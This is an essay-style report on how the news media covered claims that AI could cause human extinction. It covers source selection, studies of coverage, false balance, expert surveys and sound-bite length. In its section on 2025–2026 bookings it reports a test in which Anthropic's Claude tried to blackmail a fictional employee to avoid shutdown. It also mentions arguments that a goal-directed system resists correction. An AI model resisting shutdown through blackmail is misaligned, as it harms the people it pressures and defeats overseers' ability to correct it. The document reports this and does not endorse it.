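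Content analyses of AI coverage rarely include television, but an older University of Delaware thesis by Obozintsev covered one cable news network alongside three newspapers. Obozintsev identified a "social progress" frame and a "Pandora's box" frame, in which people release something they cannot control. The study was small and predates ChatGPT.

### Industry voices in the press

The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and universities 17%.

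Even the academics mentioned in the news often had industry ties. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in 114 news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In the American group, the 29 academics with industry ties received 71.9% of the mentions but only 19.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the American group had no mentions. The study found no significant relationship between how often other academics cited someone and how often journalists mentioned them.

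Technology companies have large publicity departments, which may get their researchers into the news, but the companies also hire academics who are already famous. Either way, an editor who asked for "a professor" to balance an executive might well have got one on a technology company's payroll.

*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) described similar results from newspapers published in Canada between 2012 and 2021. Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most cited critic of AI was Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and social scientists hardly appeared. One journalist asked the researchers who would be better to talk about AI than the person making it. *Freezing out* (2023), a journal article by the same researchers on the same subject, called AI a "cold controversy" and asked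 how people had come to embrace such a disruptive technology so uncritically.

These studies are of limited use for understanding coverage of extinction, because a source's employer is a poor guide to what the source will say. In an article published on 20 April 2023, Dandurand and colleagues described Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as experts who advocate for AI and have a vested interest in its success. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, and less than six weeks after the article appeared, both men signed the statement on extinction. Hawking, the leading critic in the Canadian count, was famous for warning that AI could end the human race. Reporters had spent a decade calling experts to praise AI, and in 2023 they called many of the same experts to warn about it. Critics of bias, labour conditions and corporate power had trouble getting into the news both before and after that change.

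All of this research is about written news, and nearly all of it is from before ChatGPT. The most useful newer study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), covers 5,846 articles published on 18 popular news websites, including those of CNN and Fox News, in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kind of situation it described, such as someone making a statement or issuing a warning. After the release, the number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and sentences about AI more often reported statements and more often mentioned people in charge, such as chief executives and lawmakers. About 99% of the Fox News articles date from after the release, so the site had barely covered AI in the six months before it.

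### Why bookers choose chief executives

Television bookers have practical reasons for wanting the head of a company as a guest. A product launch gives them a reason to schedule the interview, as GPT-4 did for ABC. The company can offer one network an exclusive, and it controls access to laboratories, prototypes and robots that look good on screen. Viewers already know Musk, so a producer can promote his interview days in advance, while few people will tune in for a professor they have never heard of.

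Networks also had a good journalistic reason to interview chief executives, though they were wrong to book nobody else. A chief executive decides what to release and can be held to account for it. Jarvis could sensibly ask Altman whether he would push a button to stop AI, while the same question to an academic would have been a thought experiment. Scott Pelley's challenge about turning Bard loose on society was likewise one for Sundar Pichai to answer.

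Journalists then keep returning to the same few sources out of habit and lack of time. The Reuters Institute interviewed British technology journalists, one of whom described a tendency, "particularly in broadcasting", to find someone plausible who speaks well and then "stick to them for maybe too long". Finding a new source takes time, and that person may be dull. Some reporters admitted reusing quotations from other outlets or press releases, so one appearance leads to several more. Another journalist estimated that they received at least one publicity email about AI every day.

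American critics noticed the same thing in 2023. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Columbia Journalism Review that coverage tends to follow what companies say their technology will do. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, said in the same article that she had taken many requests from the media. Reporters therefore knew how to find independent experts, and the absence of such experts from the most-watched interviews was more likely a choice than an oversight.

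### How much coverage was about existential risk

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best available figure for North America: 6.7% of articles reporting harms from AI mentioned an existential risk.

The researchers used GDELT to find 1.2 million English-language web articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept those from national news outlets with a usable rating of political bias and tried to download the text. About three-quarters of the downloads failed because of paywalls and dead links, leaving 42,853 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out those that reported effects of AI and summarised every negative effect it found. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries, and the model sorted the harms in them into categories the researchers had worked out by hand.

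| Share of articles reporting harms | World | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance) | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety (abuse, dangerous information) | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

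The columns add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

The percentages cover only articles that reported some harm. Worldwide, 7.2% of those 16,312 articles is about 1,180, or less than 3% of the 42,853 articles the researchers were able to read. The category is also broader than extinction, since it includes loss of control that leads to war and AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Each article counts the same whether it mentions the end of humanity in its headline or only in its last sentence.

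Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 summaries and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the categories in which it caught at least 70% of the cases that people had identified, and existential risk was one of them. The 6.7% could therefore be off by a few points, but not by enough to bring it near the figure for jobs and deception. The lack of paywalled newspapers and television in the data is a more serious problem. A network can broadcast far fewer AI stories than a newspaper can print, and those that get on air may well be the most dramatic.

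Smaller studies also show that extinction was a minor theme in print. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis at Virginia Tech, sorted 300 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* into eight frames. The frames cover subjects such as a possible AI bubble, misuse, policy, work and the environment, but none is devoted to extinction.

Many people remember 2023 as a year of AI doom, and Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian depictions had far outweighed utopian ones. Nielsen reviewed the academic research as director of the Reuters Institute in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that coverage was mostly positive and led by industry. Timing partly explains the difference, since most of the studies he reviewed end before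 ChatGPT's release. He acknowledged that early research on British headlines from 2023 found them swinging between great promise and imminent danger.

Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. Two people who read samples of sentences containing such language judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of them before the release and about two thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from fraud, cheating and other specific abuses. The rest came from threats that the writer never specified, which roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sample. Pelley's mention of people who "predict doom" is one such unspecified threat. Many vague warnings can leave an audience with a strong memory of doom even if very few stories explain how anyone would die.

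### AI risk on Fox News

Two of the four spring items came from Fox News, but extinction does not appear to have been the network's main concern. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, a study of Fox News coverage since ChatGPT, Sakina Hansen (2026) finds that the network primarily portrayed the risk from AI as a danger from China, as the left imposing its ideology, and as something for individuals to deal with. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism.

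The three frames lead to different responses than the extinction argument does. If the danger is China, the United States should build AI faster, which would increase the danger if the real threat is AI that nobody can control. If the danger is left-wing bias, a conservative chatbot would solve it. And a viewer who thinks of AI risk as a personal matter, like a telephone scam, will learn to be careful rather than ask for a law.

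Hansen used discourse analysis, which interprets how language presents a subject and whose interests that serves. This method can reveal patterns that a word count would miss, but it does not measure shares of airtime, and another analyst might group the same items differently. Hansen openly takes a normative approach and proposes a better way to talk about AI, centred on human flourishing. The study's abstract gives no sample size and does not distinguish Fox's broadcasts from its website, so readers cannot take "primarily" as a measurement of what viewers saw.

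In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 7,893 written American news articles by the political leaning of the outlet. Misuse of AI by malicious people was the leading risk in right-wing outlets, appearing in 43.1% of their articles, and many of the examples were about governments or companies making AI "woke". Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 25.7% of articles in right-wing outlets, compared with 36.7% in left-wing outlets.

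But the same researchers found that right-wing outlets gave more attention to catastrophe. When left-wing outlets called AI systems unsafe, they tended to mean that the systems were unreliable and their guardrails easy to break, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping control. In the international study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing outlets. The American sample contains only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets, so the details are uncertain.

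Musk raised both subjects in his interview with Carlson. His complaint that OpenAI was training AI to lie fits Hansen's second frame, but his warning about civilisation fits none of the three, and neither does Doocy's question at the White House. Some of the best-known coverage of the extinction claim in 2023 aired on Fox News, but the network's regular viewers probably heard more about China and political bias.

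### Are the warnings advertising?

Many critics think that executives who warn of catastrophe are promoting their products, because a technology that could end the world must be extremely powerful, and that power appeals to investors and customers. Two days after the pause letter appeared, Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times* wrote a column whose headline said that the startups selling AI want people to be afraid of it.

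The spring interviews support a weaker version of this charge. Altman used his fear as evidence that OpenAI was trustworthy, and Musk warned about AI and announced a new AI company in the same interview. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, found a similar pattern in 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The executives commonly acknowledged risks as a lead-in to proposing more technology, which is what Musk did with TruthGPT. They differed a good deal, though, and the study does not show that any of them was insincere.

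Altman on ABC, and Pichai and Demis Hassabis on *60 Minutes*, advertised their companies' caution and did not mention human extinction. This fits badly with the idea that extinction itself is the sales pitch. If talk of extinction sold chatbots, Altman had good reason to bring it up, because ABC interviewed him in the week of OpenAI's biggest launch, with millions of potential customers watching. He named disinformation and cyberattacks instead.

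Later statements are harder still to explain as advertising. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a critique of catastrophe talk, gives examples of alarming headlines, including one about Anthropic warning of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing. Companies describe risks in filings for investors largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning may be overcautious, but it seems unlikely to be an attempt to attract money.

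*How anti AI propaganda hurts the public* makes another version of the charge, that big AI companies call AI dangerous in order to block free, open-source rivals. This version is more plausible, because strict rules usually burden small firms most, and in May 2023 Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful models. But a rule that benefits a company can also be justified. Drug companies benefit from the cost of safety trials, which keeps competitors out, and people still want the trials.

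The usual reply is that many of those who warn have no AI product to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky works for a nonprofit and wants the whole industry shut down. Bengio is a university professor. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and later gave television interviews as an outsider. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 to warn about the danger. These people can still have other interests, since nonprofits need donors and authors want readers.

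This reply works well as a defence of the warnings in general, but much less well for what television broadcast in spring 2023. Bookers mostly chose the people the charge applies to. A viewer who suspected Altman or Musk of salesmanship had no disinterested guest to compare them with. The only disinterested expert in the four items was Yudkowsky, and he did not appear himself; a reporter read out a few of his words.

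Critics also say that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms. Avila, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, argues that OpenAI's emphasis on future catastrophe may divert attention from bias, disinformation and economic disruption. Dandurand and colleagues thought that coverage of the pause letter had overshadowed racism, sexism and worker exploitation. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* adds strained electricity grids, water use and surveillance to the list of harms, and argues that describing AI as an unprecedented threat gives authority to industry insiders at the expense of democratic debate.

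Warnings about extinction clearly did not dominate the written news. In North America, societal harms appeared in more than seven times as many articles as existential risks. Experiments would be needed to show whether the warnings distract audiences. Critics have a stronger case that the environment was neglected. It appeared in only 1.9% of the articles worldwide, about a quarter as many as existential risk, although data centres were already using a great deal of power and water. As for authority, people who believe the extinction argument often want governments to overrule the insiders, which was the purpose of the moratorium Yudkowsky proposed.

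### A panel without the big laboratories

*Amanpour and Company*, which PBS makes in collaboration with CNN, gave AI more time that summer and booked other guests. It devoted a 55-minute edition to AI's power and peril on 27 July 2023. PBS (2023) gives this date, and Christiane Amanpour's introduction fits it, because she mentioned the film *Oppenheimer*, which had then been in cinemas for less than a week.

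Two of Amanpour's four guests were chief executives with AI products or research to promote. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, a small AI safety company, and Priya Lakhani ran Century Tech, which makes AI for education. The other two were Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science, and Nina Schick, who had written a book on deepfakes and advised politicians. None of the four worked for OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Three were women, whereas women made up 6% of the academics in the Reuters Institute's sample.

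Amanpour began by asking each guest what kept them up at night. Schick wanted to separate the "hypothetical scenario" of AI taking over from reality, in which people decide. Leahy said a takeover was possible and that he expected it, though people could still prevent it. He compared it to the split between the ancestors of humans and of other apes, after which one side went to the moon and the other ended up at its mercy. Lakhani worried about disinformation and about failing to use AI in medicine and schools. Hall worried that a small group, mostly men, was designing the technology for everyone else.

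The panel then discussed the motives of the people giving the warnings, which none of the spring items had done. Amanpour played a clip of Altman saying that the technology could go "quite wrong", and remarked that "these guys" were making a lot of money. Leahy agreed with Altman's words but recommended watching "the hands, not the mouth". He credited Altman with asking for regulation, which he said oil executives had not done about climate change, but asked why someone so concerned would keep building the technology. Another panellist, apparently Hall, suspected scaremongering and a business bubble.

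Viewers therefore heard the extinction claim, a challenge to it and the marketing charge in one conversation, but little of the argument behind the claim. Leahy explained why a more intelligent species might win, but not why an AI would want anything that people did not. Hall disagreed but did not address his argument. She said that nobody could have written sensible rules for cars when a man with a lamp still walked in front of them, then turned to the threat that fake news posed to coming elections. Amanpour called the survival of democracy the most existential threat "beyond the elimination of the species", and the panel went on to deepfakes. The better line-up gave viewers real disagreement, but each guest had only a quarter of the time.

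### Bookings in 2025 and 2026

The companies' leaders were still the main guests two years later. On *60 Minutes*, Pelley returned to Google DeepMind and interviewed Hassabis again in April 2025, and Anderson Cooper visited Anthropic and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that November. Each report, like the one in April 2023, was built around access to a single company.

The Anthropic report differed in substance because the company's warnings were a large part of the story. Cooper discussed a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional employee to avoid being shut down. The test, though it came from the company that sells the model, gave viewers a concrete example of the third step of the extinction argument, that a system with a goal has reason to resist correction.

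Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The launch gave news bookers a reason to invite them, much as a product launch would. Yudkowsky explained the argument on Ezra Klein's podcast for *The New York Times*, which gave him far more time than a news programme would. There does not seem to be a count of how often either man appeared on network or cable news.

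Guests from outside the companies had appeared on cable before. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, a hostile column, describes how the campaigner Tristan Harris took his criticism of technology to Fox News, CNN and MSNBC after leaving Google. Even so, Coxon's reception in 2026 was a change from spring 2023. Bret Baier interviewed him on Fox News, and outlets including NBC News ran stories about him, according to The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses*. Coxon called AI possibly the most dangerous technology humanity had ever created. He also said countries had to cooperate because an arms race would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with presenting AI mainly as a Chinese threat.

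The Daily Wire's columnist objected that Coxon was too junior, had no impressive technical background and had spent very little time at Anthropic, and that the coverage left this out. Viewers should know how long a whistleblower worked at a company. But bookers will struggle to find guests everyone accepts if critics distrust senior insiders for having products to sell and former employees for never having been senior. Hinton and Bengio come closest to meeting both objections.

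## Whether the coverage was falsely balanced

Interviewing only one company's executives can mislead viewers, but research on climate coverage shows that adding a guest who disagrees can mislead them too. False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. A programme can only be falsely balanced if expert opinion is lopsided, and expert opinion on the risk of extinction from AI varied widely.

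### The studies of climate reporting

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) tested the idea on four leading American newspapers. They read 636 news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, about one in six of those their search found. Of the 340 that dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists thought.

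Television did worse. In *Lost in translation?*, Boykoff (2007) applied a similar method to the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC and to three CNN programmes between 1995 and 2004. He classed 70% of 143 segments as balanced, with shares ranging from 58% on NBC to 86% on CBS. He left out Fox News because he could not get its segments. The coders judged each segment by its tone, its emphasis and how it labelled the people it quoted, not by how long each person spoke. In a test, two coders working separately agreed about 94% of the time.

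Boykoff could call a 50–50 split biased only because he could compare it with what scientists had found. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. He also cited a review of 928 journal articles, none of which disputed that people contribute to climate change.

The earlier study's second measure covered what governments should do. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study conflated scientific findings with what should be done about them. The objection does not affect the 53% figure, which covered only the cause of the warming. The distinction matters for AI because researchers can agree on how dangerous the technology is and still disagree about a pause.

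### What two opposed experts do to an audience

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism, two each presented only one side, and the fourth was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more of them thought experts were divided. Their view of the experts seems to explain their lower certainty, since the more unsure they thought experts were, the less sure they were themselves. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, found that the balanced article also made readers less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

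Those readers may not have known how many experts were on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this by giving every participant the exact numbers. In his second study, 393 people saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two. One was that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job, with which 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

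The pair of comments made people think the economists agreed less, even though the percentages were on the same screen. The effect was large for statements that nearly all the economists accepted and small for statements that divided the economists. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the near-unanimous opinions were firm enough to guide government policy.

In Koehler's first set of studies, people estimated films' overall ratings from a count of good and bad reviews. The effects were modest, and were largest when participants had to rate each quoted review and so had to pay attention to it. Koehler suspected that a video of two experts arguing would distort perceptions more than a line or two of text, but he did not test this.

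Journalists can partly correct the distortion by stating the weight of the evidence. In three experiments on climate change, Megan Imundo and David Rapp found in 2022 that reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree. This happened whether or not the contrarian had any expertise, and even when the view of most scientists appeared beside it. People who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimates, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), Rapp compared the problem to 99 doctors who recommend surgery and one who does not. Most patients would listen to the 99, but television tends to show one doctor from each side.

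These results are compatible with Koehler's, even though his participants were misled with the weight of the evidence in front of them. Everyone he compared had the numbers, so his result shows that a staged disagreement weakens their effect. Imundo and Rapp showed that plainly stating the weight of the evidence undoes much of the influence of such a disagreement.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports the experiment most like television, in which 887 people in Germany saw mock television debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of the vaccine faced three opponents, and in others five faced one. There was no evidence that outnumbering the opponents reduced their influence, but warning viewers beforehand about false balance did. The warning worked whether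 or not an advocate answered the opponent's claims, although the participants were well educated and may have been unusually receptive to it. Telling viewers where most experts stand may therefore be more effective than booking extra guests to show it.

### What AI researchers believed

In autumn 2023, after the spring broadcasts and the statement on extinction, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They varied the wording of the questions about extinction and put each question to only some of the participants.

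| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

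The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The first three questions measure existential risk, which covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the chance of everyone dying may be lower.

The third row is a reason for caution in quoting these numbers. Failure to control AI is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so its probability cannot be higher than that in the first row, yet the median estimate was twice as high. Each respondent answered at most one of the first three questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning loss of control probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed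 by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

Only 15% of the people invited took part. Grace and colleagues consider this normal for a large survey of experts, but it would skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to respond. They also point out that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. The survey measures disagreement well. About 68% of participants thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

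The publicity of 2023 seems to have changed few researchers' minds. Grace's team had put two of the same questions to about 150 people each in 2022, and the medians were also 5% and 10%. On the broader question about long-run outcomes, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Experts were still divided in 2025. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), set out to explain why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% while Yann LeCun thought it was effectively zero. Many of the experts surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.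 Part of the disagreement was related to how familiar people were with the safety argument, perhaps because the argument persuades those who hear it, or because people who are already worried seek it out.

Estimates of the risk vary so widely that a broadcaster could accurately cite one to support almost any tone. Two newer figures come from people who are not AI researchers. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, of which AI contributed about three percentage points. At Harvard, people attending a public event on the subject were asked a question adapted from Grace's survey before it began, and their average answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between that average and Grace's results partly to who attends such events, along with changes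 to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

### Does the idea fit AI?

Whether the coverage was falsely balanced depends on which claim a programme put up for debate. Researchers disagreed about the size of the risk, so a debate between two of them on that question would not have hidden a consensus. Koehler's results suggest that such a debate would mislead viewers very little. Researchers were also split on what to do. When Grace's team asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 38% chose something faster, and the rest chose the current speed. A debate about the pause letter would therefore have fairly reflected a split among researchers.

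Only one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more, so the prediction of near-certain doom that Peter Doocy quoted at the White House was a minority view among them. But 58% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, so most had not dismissed the idea as science fiction. Seventy percent thought AI safety research deserved a higher priority.

In spring 2023 a producer could have used the 2022 survey to explain all this in a sentence or two. Rebecca Jarvis may have had the survey in mind when she asked Sam Altman about a 5% chance of the end of the world, since 5% was the median answer to one of its questions. She does not seem to have told viewers where the number came from, so it sounded like one she had made up to test him.

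### Too much weight or too little

Critics of the coverage made opposite complaints. Some, including Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, thought that journalists took a speculative fear far too seriously. Their case is that biased software, the exploitation of workers and false information have victims whom reporters can interview and laws could help now. Estimates of extinction risk, in their view, are guesses that shift with the wording of the question, made by people with no record of forecasting such things. Airing a guess beside a documented harm makes the guess seem better supported than it is and leaves less time to cover the harm. This argument holds even if extinction is possible.

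Grace's survey gives this complaint some support. More than half of the participants who were asked about people's concerns over future AI risks and answered thought those concerns were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked which AI problems deserved substantial or extreme concern, 86% chose the spread of false information and 71% chose worsening inequality.

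Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were treating a serious warning as a curiosity. In an April 2023 essay for *TIME*, Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Governments would drop everything else, and reporters would take the threat seriously. On this view, the range of expert opinion is newsworthy in itself, because a danger of that size calls for action even if most experts expect to survive it, and a consensus could come too late.

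Tegmark's "half" matches the 48% in the 2022 survey. His asteroid comparison has a weakness, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and would soon agree on the odds, while AI researchers have no similar way to calculate the risk. Gebru and Bender would say that the news should not report a number that isn't based on measurement. Tegmark could reply that being unable to calculate the danger is a poor reason to keep building AI.

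Researchers could test both complaints by coding broadcasts, though nobody seems to have done this for American television. The first would gain support if extinction took up more airtime than bias, labour and surveillance, if presenters treated it as established, or if stories about present harms became rarer as stories about extinction multiplied. The second would gain support if programmes mentioned extinction without giving reasons, or if presenters joked about it or asked fewer follow-up questions than they do about pandemics or nuclear threats. Both complaints could be right, because a programme can frighten people with a conclusion without taking the argument for it seriously.

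Gebru and Bender were right that the four spring items shut out critics like them, none of whom spoke. But executives talking about their own products took up most of the time on ABC and CBS. Talk of extinction took the critics' place only, perhaps, on Tucker Carlson's programme, where Musk's warning was the main feature. The evidence for the other complaint is better, since the press secretary laughed, CBS mentioned doom only in passing and ABC cut the exchange about the end of the world from its article.

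### Four broadcasts without an opponent

Boykoff's category of balanced coverage requires two competing views, and none of the four items had an expert on each side.

| Item | Who spoke, apart from journalists | Source of the hope | Source of the worry | Opposing expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Two OpenAI executives | Altman | Altman, prompted by Jarvis | None |
| White House briefing | The press secretary | None offered | Yudkowsky, paraphrased by Doocy | None |
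| CBS | Six Google employees | Google's executives | Google's executives and the narration | None |
| Carlson | Musk | Musk | Musk | None |

Three of the four were single-source segments, and the briefing was an exchange with an official.

The single-source segments had a kind of balance. Altman talked about curing diseases and about disinformation, Sundar Pichai expressed both excitement and concern, and Musk warned that AI could destroy civilisation, then described the chatbot he hoped would prevent this. Holding both attitudes is fairly typical of the field and no cause for suspicion. In Grace's survey, 64% of researchers gave some chance to extremely good outcomes and some to extremely bad ones.

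The balance was flawed because one interested party supplied both sides. An executive who presents the case against his own product chooses which dangers to mention and how manageable they sound. The discussion seems complete, so viewers have less reason to notice that no outsider is present than if the guest had only praised the product.

Hearing the same source several times can also make a claim more convincing. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people made-up news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts and a pessimistic article that cited a fifth. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the first group was 15 points more confident than the third that the economy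 would keep improving, and the second group was 13 points more confident than the third. The difference between the first two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

The participants had noticed the repetition, since most could pick out the names of the experts they had read about. The result was much the same when the articles were student essays, whose writers could not have checked the claims themselves.

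The closest match in the spring coverage came after ABC's interview with Altman, when story after story repeated his remark about being a little bit scared. A reader who saw it on several sites might have felt that alarm was spreading through the industry, though all the stories drew on a single interview. The CBS report is a looser match. Its six speakers were different people with their own expertise, but they had the same employer, and viewers may have counted them as six separate opinions.

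### When guests did disagree

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a direct debate about extinction in Toronto rather than on American cable news. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each side had an eminent AI scientist, and the audience heard people who knew the subject answer each other's arguments. None of the four was there to launch a product, but LeCun worked for Meta, so the panel was not free of commercial interests.

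The audience voted 67% to 33% for the motion beforehand and 64% to 36% afterwards. The three-point shift is small, and people who buy tickets to such a debate are no more typical of the public than the audience at Harvard.

The two-sided vote also obscured how likely people thought extinction was. Someone who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could reasonably vote either way, depending on what they count as a threat. Koehler suggested that seeing two opposed experts may lead people to sort all experts into two groups. This makes a tiny minority on climate change look like half of the field, whereas on AI it would hide the experts with intermediate views. A cable debate between Yudkowsky and LeCun would have hidden them even more than the Toronto debate did, because Yudkowsky considers extinction nearly certain and LeCun puts the chance near zero.

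Equal time does not guarantee an equal hearing either. Boykoff and Boykoff noted that new and complicated ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time favours whoever defends the familiar view. Explaining why a machine would resist being switched off takes several minutes, but an opponent can call it science fiction in two seconds. Christiane Amanpour's panel in July, the nearest thing to a debate on American television that summer, had this problem, since Connor Leahy got through only part of his reasoning.

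Leahy, who expected AI to take over, also held a view far from the typical researcher's. A guest who put the risk at 5% or 10% and could explain why it was neither lower nor higher would have represented the field better, but would have been harder to advertise.

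## How segment length cut the argument down

Even a well-chosen expert gets only a few seconds at a time on the evening news. In coverage of presidential elections, which researchers have measured most often, the average sound bite fell from about 43 seconds in 1968 to about 9 in 1988. The whole argument that AI could cause human extinction takes only a few seconds longer than nine to state, and ABC, CBS and Tucker Carlson all had far more time than that.

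### Sound bites since 1968

Kiku Adatto studied campaign coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC and found that the average sound bite from a presidential candidate shrank from 42.3 seconds in 1968 to 9.8 in 1988. Almost half of the sound bites in 1968 lasted 40 seconds or more, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in 1988.

In *Sound Bite Democracy*, Hallin also timed sound bites from ordinary voters. Between 1968 and 1988, theirs shrank from 13.6 seconds to 4.2, while those from candidates and other prominent people shrank from 48.9 seconds to 8.9. All sound bites together filled 17.6% of election coverage in 1968 but only 5.7% in 1988. In 1968, reporters often set the scene and let a politician talk. By 1988, they were fitting pieces of what the politician said into a story with its own theme, which they ended with their own conclusion.

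Hallin attributed this to better editing, the distrust of politicians that followed Vietnam and Watergate, and growing pressure on news programmes to make money. Editing skill cannot be the whole explanation, because film editors in 1968 already made short clips of voters but did not think it appropriate to do the same to Richard Nixon. The length of a sound bite is therefore partly an editorial choice, and a network can run longer ones for a subject it thinks important.

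The Center for Media and Public Affairs found that sound bites averaged 7.3 seconds in the 1992 primaries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Networks Adjust Election Coverage*. Miller reports the same figure from the center for the presidential candidates in 2000. Kaplan and Hale's *Local TV Coverage of the 2000 General Election* found a longer average that year, 14 seconds, on 74 local stations.

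Bucy and Grabe's *Taking Television Seriously* extended Hallin's work to the four elections from 1992 to 2004. In Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the results, sound bites lasted about eight seconds and each story had a little over two. In an average two-minute story, the candidates spoke for less than 20 seconds and journalists filled more than half the time.

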